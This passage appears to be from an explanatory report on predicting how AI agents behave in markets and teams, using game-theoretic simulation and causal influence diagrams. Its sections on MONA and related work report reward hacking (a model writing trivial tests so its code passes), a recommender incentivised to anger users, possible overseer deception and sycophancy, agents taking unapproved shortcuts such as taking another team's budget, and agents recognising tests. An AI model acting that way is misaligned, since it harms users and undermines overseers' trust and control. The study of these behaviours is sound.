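If a share x of agents use A, an agent using A earns 10x + 4(1 − x) on average and one using B earns 12x + 2(1 − x). These are equal when x is one half, and every agent then earns 7. The predicted outcome is this even split, because it is stable. When 60% of agents use A, B earns 8 and A earns 7.6, so B spreads. When 40% use A, A earns 6.4 and B earns 6, so A spreads.

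Suppose the search finds a strategy C that earns 11 against A and 5 against B. C averages 8 against the half-and-half mixture, which is more than 7, so the analyst adds it to the table. The analyst then simulates the three new combinations and gets the following results.

| | Other uses A | Other uses B | Other uses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent uses B | 12 | 2 | 3 |
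| Agent uses C | 11 | 5 | 6 |

C earns more than A whatever the other agent does, so nobody has a reason to use A. Once A is ruled out, C also earns more than B in every case. The new prediction is that everyone uses C and earns 6, which is worse for all of them than the old mixture. An analyst who considered only A and B would miss this.

### Finding the strategies that matter

The search often uses reinforcement learning. A method called policy-space response oracles trains a new network against the current solution, adds it to the table and solves the game again. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies a similar loop to programs written by language models. The strategies can also be the models themselves. *CoopEval* (2026) includes payoff tables for a game in which each player chooses which language model will play for it. Such a table can help predict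 which models their owners will keep using, and so how selection will change the population.

Searching for more strategies can make the prediction worse before it improves. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies in which adding them one at a time gives a new equilibrium each time. The most an agent could gain by switching from the predicted equilibrium to any of the four strategies is 3 after the first is added, 4 after the second, 5 after the third and zero after the fourth, so stopping at three gives a worse prediction than stopping at one. Training only against the latest equilibrium can also produce strategies that do badly against anything else, so some versions of the method also train against older opponents.

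The number of combinations is another difficulty. In one of Wellman and colleagues' examples, three bidders compete in three successive auctions, each bidding 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to it. There are 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. After 10,000 simulations of each, the only equilibrium was for everyone to bid 30%. Each bidder earned 51.5 at that equilibrium, while a bidder that switched to 50% on its own earned 44.2. Since 30% was the lowest bid tested, the next step would be to test lower ones.

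Ten interchangeable agents choosing among five strategies can combine them in 1,001 ways, and twenty agents choosing among ten strategies can combine them in about 10 million. To keep the number manageable, analysts sometimes use a few players to represent many. One study of financial markets used four or six players to represent up to 216 agents, and found that the errors were small compared with the ordinary variation in the markets. The errors will not always be small, since in the naming game the size of the group changed which word it settled on.

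If the marketplace has only old records and no simulator, it cannot fill in data for combinations that never occurred. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem in a game where two players divide a pool of items in at most ten turns. Even in this short game, the data are very unlikely to cover every strategy.

### How many simulations are enough?

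Suppose that, by chance, the simulations of B against B average 5 instead of the true 2. B then appears to earn 12x + 5(1 − x), which is more than A earns at any value of x, so the prediction changes from an even mixture to all B. In the real game, an agent surrounded by B earns 2 by playing B and could earn 4 by switching to A.

Any estimate above 4 for B against B has the same effect if the other payoffs are right. If single simulation results have a standard deviation of 6, the average of ten will be above 4 about 15% of the time.

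Wellman and colleagues give a formula for the number of simulations, m, that each combination needs:

m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

Here c is the range of payoffs that a single simulation can produce, K is the number of payoffs in the table, and ε is the largest acceptable error. The chance that any estimate is off by more than ε is at most δ.

The mixture of A and B exists because B does better than A against A (12 to 10) and A does better than B against B (4 to 2). Both gaps are 2, so errors below 1 cannot reverse either. If single payoffs range from −10 to 20 and δ is 5%, the formula gives 2,284 simulations of each combination.

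That many simulations are enough to predict reliably that both strategies survive, but not that they split evenly. With errors just under 1, the predicted share of A could be almost anything. Keeping it between 25% and 75% requires errors of no more than 0.5, which takes four times as many simulations, or about 9,100.

These figures are cautious because the formula allows for the worst possible spread of results. If the analyst knows that the standard deviation is 6, a different formula reduces the 2,284 to 467. Wellman and colleagues give an auction example with only 20 simulations per combination. The guaranteed limit on the error was about 5.6, but the solution was almost exact, since an agent could have gained only 0.01 by departing from it.

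Bootstrapping gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty once the simulations have finished. The analyst redraws the recorded payoffs at random, allowing repeats, rebuilds the table and checks how well the original solution holds up. In the auction example, the analyst could be 95% confident, based on 50 redrawn tables, that an agent could gain no more than 0.72 by departing from the solution. In the unlucky case above, where ten simulations of B against B averaged 5, about 30% of the redrawn averages would be below 4, so the analyst would know not to trust the prediction of all B.

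Simulations can take a lot of computing time. In a competition between trading agents that ran simulated computer manufacturers, each run took seven hours of processor time, so 2,284 runs of each of three strategy combinations would take one processor about five and a half years. Some strategies had met better market conditions than others, so researchers adjusted the results for consumer demand, which cut the number of runs needed by up to half. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) also stresses that simulations have to sample many random conditions.

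With language models, even a very precise average may apply only to one version of a model and one set of instructions. Running the same simulation more times does not reduce the uncertainty about whether the average holds for other versions or instructions.

### What if there are several equilibria?

With the £50 fee on listings below £20, the two kettle shops have two stable equilibria, one at £20 and one at £16. These differ by £250 a day for each shop and £4 a kettle for customers, but the payoffs alone don't determine which one the shops will reach. In a third equilibrium, each shop chooses at random and charges £20 about 94% of the time, but this equilibrium is unstable and so unlikely to occur.

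An analyst can choose between the equilibria by adding an assumption about how the agents learn. With the replicator equation, for example, the outcome depends on the shops' starting prices. Another method, α-Rank, assumes that agents occasionally try other strategies and that successful ones spread. It then ranks strategies by how common they are in the long run. This produces a single ranking, but it depends on the assumed process. It may be safest to report every stable equilibrium and run live learners from several starting points.

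Sampling error adds to the problem. The £20 equilibrium exists because a shop earns £10 more by matching a £20 rival than by undercutting it, so both profit estimates must be accurate to within £5. If daily profits vary by up to £600, the cautious formula requires more than 36,000 simulated days for each combination.

Despite these difficulties, the method can test a rule before anyone introduces it. In the manufacturing competition, agents bought far too many supplies. The organisers could have made storage more expensive, so researchers built and solved a separate table for each of several storage costs. They found that higher costs reduced the buying, but that no reasonable cost would solve the problem.

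### Tracing an agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram uses less information. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe three kinds of node:

- A decision node is something the agent chooses.
- A utility node is something it is trying to maximise.
- A chance node is anything else that matters, such as a customer's mood or the weather.

Arrows show what directly affects what. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop, so something that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

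To find out whether an agent could have an incentive to control a variable X, the analyst looks for a path that follows the arrows from the decision to X and on to the utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

Everitt and colleagues proved that without such a path, the agent has no incentive to control X, whatever the numbers are. If there is such a path, at least one set of numbers would give the agent that incentive. A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but not whether it exists in a particular case or how strong it is.

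A path from a decision through a variable to the agent's objective shows that the decision can affect the variable and that the variable can affect the objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects attendance and therefore test results. Student illness also affects attendance, and the lecturer would benefit from reducing it. But putting the lecture online or not has no effect on illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to use that decision to reduce it.

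### A recommender that changes its users

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's preferences:

posts → clicks

posts → preferences → clicks

The second path passes through users' preferences, so the system may have an incentive to change them. In an invented example, users at first click on 50% of balanced posts and 45% of angry ones. A month of angry posts makes them angrier, and they then click on 65% of such posts. A system rewarded for clicks at the end of the month does best by showing angry posts.

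To measure the incentive, the analyst keeps the angry posts but assumes the users have the preferences they would have had after a month of balanced posts. The click rate is then 45%. Changing the users' preferences therefore adds 20 percentage points to the click rate, and without that effect, balanced posts would be the better choice. The formal definition uses the same comparison. An incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, letting X alone respond to a different decision would change expected utility.

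Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the objective. The system is now rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts each post would get if the user still had his or her original preferences. The predicted click rate is 45% for angry posts and 50% for balanced ones, so the system chooses balanced posts. The posts can still change the user's preferences, but no arrow leads from the changed preferences to the reward.

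The separate model has to be trained carefully, because data from users whom the recommender had already made angrier would lead it to predict more clicks on angry posts. The path would then return through the training data, in the kind of feedback loop Perdomo and colleagues described. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks a post would get if the user saw it on its own.

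Removing an incentive does not prevent the effect. If users had clicked on 55% of angry posts from the start, the redesigned system would still show them angry posts and make them angrier as a side effect. The owner would need a separate rule to stop that.

### Breaking a path in a language model's training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) removed such a path in *MONA* while training Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the code, and part of its reward depended on whether the code passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both steps, which creates a path from the model's choice of tests, through the tests themselves, to the reward for the code.

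The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not written. The researchers then rewarded each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it would be later. Models trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The result held across ten training runs of each kind, although each task had only two steps.

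Each action can still affect the reward through the overseer's opinion, so the model could gain by misleading the overseer. The method also does nothing to prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within one step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example.

### What an agent responds to

Diagrams can also show which facts an agent has a reason to take into account. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects grades. The best predictions therefore depend on race, even though race is not an input. Gender is an input but does not affect grades in this example, so the system can ignore it. Removing the school from the inputs would remove the incentive to respond to race.

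In other cases, designers want the agent to respond. An agent with an incentive to respond to its shutdown button will stop when somebody presses it.

### Diagrams with several agents

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains how to extend the diagrams to multiple agents by giving each one its own decision and utility nodes. In one example, an agent tries to deter an adversary that is deciding whether to launch an aggressive operation. If the arrows represent causal relationships whatever policies the agents choose, the diagram is called a causal game. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) covers causal games in detail.

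For the two kettle shops, both prices affect both profits. If the second shop sees the first shop's price before setting its own, there is also an arrow from one price to the other. The first shop's price can then affect its own profit through its rival's price:

first shop's price → second shop's price → first shop's profit

The first shop may gain by influencing its rival, for example by keeping its price at £20 so that the rival does the same. Hiding the first shop's price from the rival removes this path. The diagram gives a reason why sellers with less access to rivals' prices might collude less, as Keppo and colleagues found.

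However, the path test has been proved only for a single decision. To use it here, the analyst has to assume a fixed policy for the second shop and treat its price as a chance node. If both shops can change their policies, the analyst has to solve for an equilibrium instead, which requires knowing the payoffs.

The effect of a new rule also depends on whether the agents can respond to it. Suppose both shops charge £16 when the marketplace introduces the £50 fee. If their policies are fixed, each pays the fee and earns £250. If they can choose new policies, they might both raise their prices to £20 and earn £500. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a general way to classify such changes.

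### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

Both methods assume that agents are good at finding ways to achieve their goals. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentives predict behaviour imperfectly, and only for an agent that is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, separate three questions: whether a behaviour would improve the agent's performance, whether the agent would discover this through its learning method, given enough training, and whether the agent actually behaves that way. They show that the answer to the second question can change while the reward stays the same.

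In one test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned the agent half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next, so constant cooperation earned more in the long run. Agents trained to consider only the current round should defect, and in the test they did.

They then trained populations of these agents, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many populations started to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent copying. Selection favoured a long-term benefit that the individual agents' weight updates did not account for.

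Cooperation in this game looks harmless, but the same process could reward a recommender for changing its users. In a simulated news service, adding selection made the recommender accurate sooner but also made users' interests change more. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that they could not benefit from their own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

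Even without selection, a Q-learning agent that ignored future rewards cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher rewards that followed earlier cooperation. A causal influence diagram would show the same path from action to later reward for all these learners, including the ones that defected.

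Language models with fixed weights do not always act on an incentive either. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten such models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent facing a budget shortfall could request an extension or take credits from another team without approval.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), even though it would have helped in seven of the eight versions of each task. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those 86 runs. The rate was 15.7 percentage points higher when the official procedure could not work than in the matching version where it could. The path test cannot predict this difference, because the shortcut leads to success in both versions. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

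Agents themselves can also use the diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a diagram of its task, consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. This method uses the diagram to influence the agent's behaviour in context rather than to predict it from outside.

### Choosing a method

A marketplace considering a new rule could start with a diagram, because drawing one takes little effort and may reveal an incentive nobody had noticed. If the diagram shows competing incentives, the marketplace can run simulations to estimate which is stronger. If the simulations produce several equilibria, it can use a model of learning to estimate which one the agents will reach. The table includes the two methods from earlier sections.

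| Method | What it needs | What it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical game-theoretic analysis | A simulator, candidate strategies and enough runs | Which combinations of strategies give no agent a reason to switch? | It omits an important strategy, sampling error changes the solution, or there are several equilibria |
| Causal influence diagrams | The agent's objective and a map of what affects what | What might the agent gain by influencing or responding to? | The map lacks an arrow, or the agent never learns to act on the incentive |
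| Learning dynamics | Payoffs, a learning rule and a starting point | Where does learning lead, and does it settle? | The real agents learn by a different rule |
| Mean-field models | How each agent responds to what it sees, in a very large population | How does the share of agents in each state change? | The group is small enough for chance to matter, or agents meet only certain others |

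## How accurate are predictions made from the structure of a system?

An operator can make predictions from a payoff table or a causal diagram, but they are only useful if they hold for agents and settings that nobody has measured yet. Many of the successes so far came from easier tests. For example, De Marzo and colleagues' formula correctly identified which groups would stay stuck on a disfavoured opinion, but they had fitted it to the same models. Two studies of language-model teams used a harder test, in which the researchers held out some of their results and tried to predict them.

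### Predicting how well a team will do

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The figures here come from the paper's 2026 revision. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and crafting items in Minecraft. The researchers compared five structures:

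- A single agent works alone.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they produce.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents talk to one another.

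Every structure had the same tools and task instructions, and a similar total amount of computing. The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study company filings and news in parallel, centralised teams had an average success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for single agents. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, independent teams averaged 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for single agents. Across all six sets of tasks, teams did about as well as single agents on average.

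The researchers then fitted an equation with 20 coefficients to predict the success rate. Its inputs included the model's general ability, the number of tools, how often a single agent succeeded at the task, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages the agents exchanged. They fitted the equation to four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every combination once. The cross-validated R² was 0.373.

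An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than always guessing the average. The equation explains about 37% of the variation in success rates. Its typical error is only about 21% smaller than the error from guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.373) is about 0.79. Some of the remaining variation is noise, which no equation could explain. For two of the six sets, each success rate comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

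Most of the equation's accuracy also had little to do with how the teams were organised. A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360. The other 16 coefficients added 0.013, while the score had a standard deviation of 0.17 across the five rounds of testing. The full equation was also the worst of four versions on AIC, a measure that penalises extra coefficients. The paper describes it as the best, but lower AIC values are better. The researchers also gave each structure the same coordination figures for every task, so those figures add little information beyond the structure's name.

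Choosing the best structure was easier than predicting its success rate. The equation chose correctly for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 54% for predictions based on ability alone and 20% for random choice. However, those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks as the rest.

The equation did much worse on three newer models, which Kim and colleagues tested on web research. For all three, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best each time. Over all 15 results, the equation's average error was 7.7 percentage points. Guessing 42% every time would have given an average error of 4.6 points, although nobody could have known in advance to choose 42%.

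Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. But decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time.

The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than the paper suggests. Results from the same set of tasks tend to resemble one another, so the researchers ran a stricter analysis to allow for this. In that analysis, the coefficient that represents the rule was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The researchers support the rule by citing a different coefficient, which remained significant (p = 0.004) but shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well.

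### What an error amplification of 17 means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed 53% of the time, independent teams 63% (1.2 times as often), and centralised teams about as often as single agents. The amplification figures therefore do not measure how many more wrong answers the teams gave.

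The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' output text, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. It is therefore hard to interpret for independent teams, whose members do not coordinate. When the researchers classified errors by type, they found no coordination failures in those teams. In the regression, error amplification alone had no significant effect on success, but it did in combination with the single-agent success rate.

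The failure rates are still consistent with the idea that checking agents' work helps. But the independent teams did not vote, and a simple majority vote might have removed some of their errors without an orchestrator.

### How many opinions is a team worth?

Adding agents helps less if they all give the same answer. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes a formula for how much less it helps. The effect is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, showed that output per person fell as groups grew.

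If N agents give answers with a correlation of ρ, the team is worth this many independent opinions:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Thirty agents are worth 30 opinions if ρ is 0 and one opinion if ρ is 1. The correlation may also change with the size of the team, so Bertalanič and Fortuna write it as ρ = cN^(−β), which gives

N_eff = N / [1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)]

The constant c sets the overall level of correlation, and the exponent β sets how fast that correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the team's worth levels off at 1/c as agents join. If β is between 0 and 1, its worth keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. If β is 1 or more, its worth eventually grows in proportion to its size.

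In one test, up to 30 copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B debated difficult arithmetic problems. The fitted values were c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. For 30 agents, N^(−β) is about 0.95, so

N_eff = 30 / (1 + 0.57 × 29 × 0.95) ≈ 1.8

Five agents were worth about 1.5 opinions, and the other 25 added only about a quarter of an opinion. When each agent reread its own earlier answer instead of its teammates' answers, 30 agents were worth about 5.8 opinions.

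"Opinions" is a loose term here, because the researchers calculated these figures from the variety of the final answers. Thirty agents that independently reached the right answer would count as one opinion. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of the model counted as only about 1.1 opinions before they had seen one another's answers, so debate cannot explain the low figure.

More variety does not always help either, because wrong answers to arithmetic problems can all be different. When the researchers counted only whether each answer was right, the teams' worth levelled off with or without debate. Accuracy rose from about 10% to 26% when agents debated and to 28% when they reread their own answers. This difference is much smaller than the one between 1.8 and 5.8 opinions.

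The formula predicted the variety of answers in larger teams well. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted it to teams of two, three and five agents, then predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was between 5% and 12% for three families of models, while two standard growth curves were off by more than 30%. This is good evidence that a small pilot can show when adding agents will stop increasing variety, but not that a pilot with one model or task can predict the results for another.

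The theory also predicts that agreement depends on the number of teammates each agent reads multiplied by the number of rounds. Reading two teammates for six rounds should therefore produce as much agreement as reading four for three. In arithmetic teams of 30, agreement was 0.59 in one case and 0.63 in the other, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The prediction was less accurate when agents read fewer answers in total. On the multiple-choice questions, three arrangements where this product was four gave agreement between 0.84 and 0.97.

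Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that mixing model families was the only change they tested that raised the limit on how many opinions a team is worth. On arithmetic, the limit was about 2.9 for teams of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, compared with 1.8 for teams of only Qwen agents. But on graduate-level science questions, it was about 1.8 for both the mixed teams and teams of only Llama agents. Some of the apparent benefit of mixing may therefore come from having fewer Qwen agents.

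### When past behaviour does not settle future behaviour

Both studies predict new results from measured ones without using information about what the agents believe about their surroundings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that, without this information, it can be impossible to determine how an agent will behave in a new environment, however much data an observer has.

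In one setup, an agent knows what each of its actions leads to in its current environment and chooses the one it expects to work best. An observer sees the results of every action but not the agent's internal model of the world. The environment then changes, and the observer tries to predict what the agent will do.

In one example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the first environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients and A works for half of them. In the second environment, every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Two different models of the world fit everything the observer saw in the first environment.

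| | Success with A | Success with B | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 40% | 60% | B |
| Second environment, if the agent has world model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second environment, if the agent has world model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The old data show how the treatments will work only for the 40% of patients who would have had healthy blood pressure without the drug. Nobody has seen how either treatment works for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Healthy blood pressure may have made B work, or it may only have been a sign that a patient was fit. In the second environment, B could therefore work for 40% to 100% of patients, and A for 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either choice.

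If 80% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure and responded in the same way, B would work for at least 80% of all patients and A for at most 60%, so the observer would know that the agent would choose B. With these response rates, the prediction is certain whenever more than two thirds of patients start with healthy blood pressure. An agent's behaviour in a new environment is thus easier to predict when the conditions there were already common in the old one.

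The same problem could affect a marketplace. Suppose a kettle shop's rival has charged £20 only on busy days, and the marketplace then requires the rival to charge £20 every day. Nobody has seen what the shop's agent earns on a quiet day when the rival charges £20, so the agent's past prices may not be enough to predict what it will charge.

An observer can narrow down what the agent might do by watching it in more environments or learning more about what causes what. But if the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. The range of possible behaviour also widens if the agent's learned goal only roughly matches the one the observer measures.

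The limits that Bellot and colleagues describe apply to what an observer can prove from an agent's behaviour. A good guess may still be possible, and examining the agent's internal workings might reveal more. If the agent keeps learning after the change, through weight updates or by reading its results, its first choices will still depend on what it believed beforehand, but its later choices will reflect what actually happens.

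### From simulation to use

Moving from a simulation to real use changes many conditions at once. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite a robotics example in which simple rhythmic movements scored about as well in simulation as policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the scores did not show how either would perform with noisy sensors. When the sensors became noisy, the trained policies got much worse, while the simple movements kept working because they did not use the sensors.

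Vaid's experiments showed that the wording of instructions can matter as much as the structure for language-model agents. Kim and colleagues used the same instructions for every structure, which made the comparison fairer, but they did not tune the instructions for any model or structure. They acknowledge that tuning might change the results.

Models also change quickly. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 before Kim and colleagues could test it on their last two sets of tasks. The three newer models they tested had the same general ability score, but their success rates on web research ranged from 34% to 45% when each worked alone. Even a reliable rule based on a single agent's success could therefore lead to a different recommendation after an upgrade. A newer Claude model also nearly eliminated the ethics gap in Shen and colleagues' consultancy tasks.

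If agents recognise a test, as newer models may have done in AISI's replays, a prediction it confirms may hold only for agents that know they are being watched. Making a simulation more realistic helps, but it is hard to be sure that the agents believe it is real.

Mixed populations are harder to predict than groups of identical agents. In a small test of 13 mixed teams, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. One centralised team, in which a weaker Claude model directed stronger ones, scored 42%. The paper gives the all-strong team's score as 32% in one place and 43% in another, so it is unclear whether mixing helped. Large differences can also arise by chance with few runs, as in Emergence World.

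### How to test a prediction

Suppose a marketplace predicts that hiding rivals' past prices from its sellers' agents will make kettles cheaper. Before running any simulations, it should write down how far it expects prices to fall, how it will measure the fall, and what result would count against the prediction. Fixing the hypothesis and analysis in advance, as Vaid did, makes it harder to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. The marketplace should also record a simple forecast, such as no change in price, because a complicated method is worth using only if it predicts more accurately than a simple one.

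The test should then change only one feature, so both groups of sellers need the same models, instructions, costs and customers. Removing the price history also shortens the agents' input, which might affect them in other ways, so the marketplace could replace the history with irrelevant text of the same length. Bertalanič and Fortuna used a control of this kind, giving agents their teammates' answers to unrelated questions. On arithmetic, this produced almost the same variety of answers as letting agents reread their own work. For agents that shop online, Cherep and colleagues describe software that intercepts web pages and changes one detail, such as a price or a rating, to see whether the agent's choice changes.

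The marketplace also needs to test many whole markets, because sellers in the same market influence one another. Suppose average prices vary between similar markets with a standard deviation of £1.50. The marketplace would need about 36 markets with the price history and 36 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a £1 fall at the usual 5% significance level. With seven of each, it could reliably detect only a fall of more than £2.

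The next step is to repeat the comparison with several models, including mixtures and, if possible, a model released after the marketplace prediction was recorded. The comparison should also hold back entire settings, such as a product with different demand or a market with more sellers, because leaving out random runs from familiar settings is an easier test. For example, Kim and colleagues' equation usually chose the right structure within the six sets of tasks, but they acknowledge that predicting success rates on a new set is much harder.

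Finally, the marketplace could hide past prices in a random selection of real product categories and compare those categories with the rest. If sellers often use the same agent in several categories, the marketplace should keep those categories in the same group. Even a successful trial covers only the agents that took part, so the marketplace should repeat the trial on a small scale when many sellers change models.
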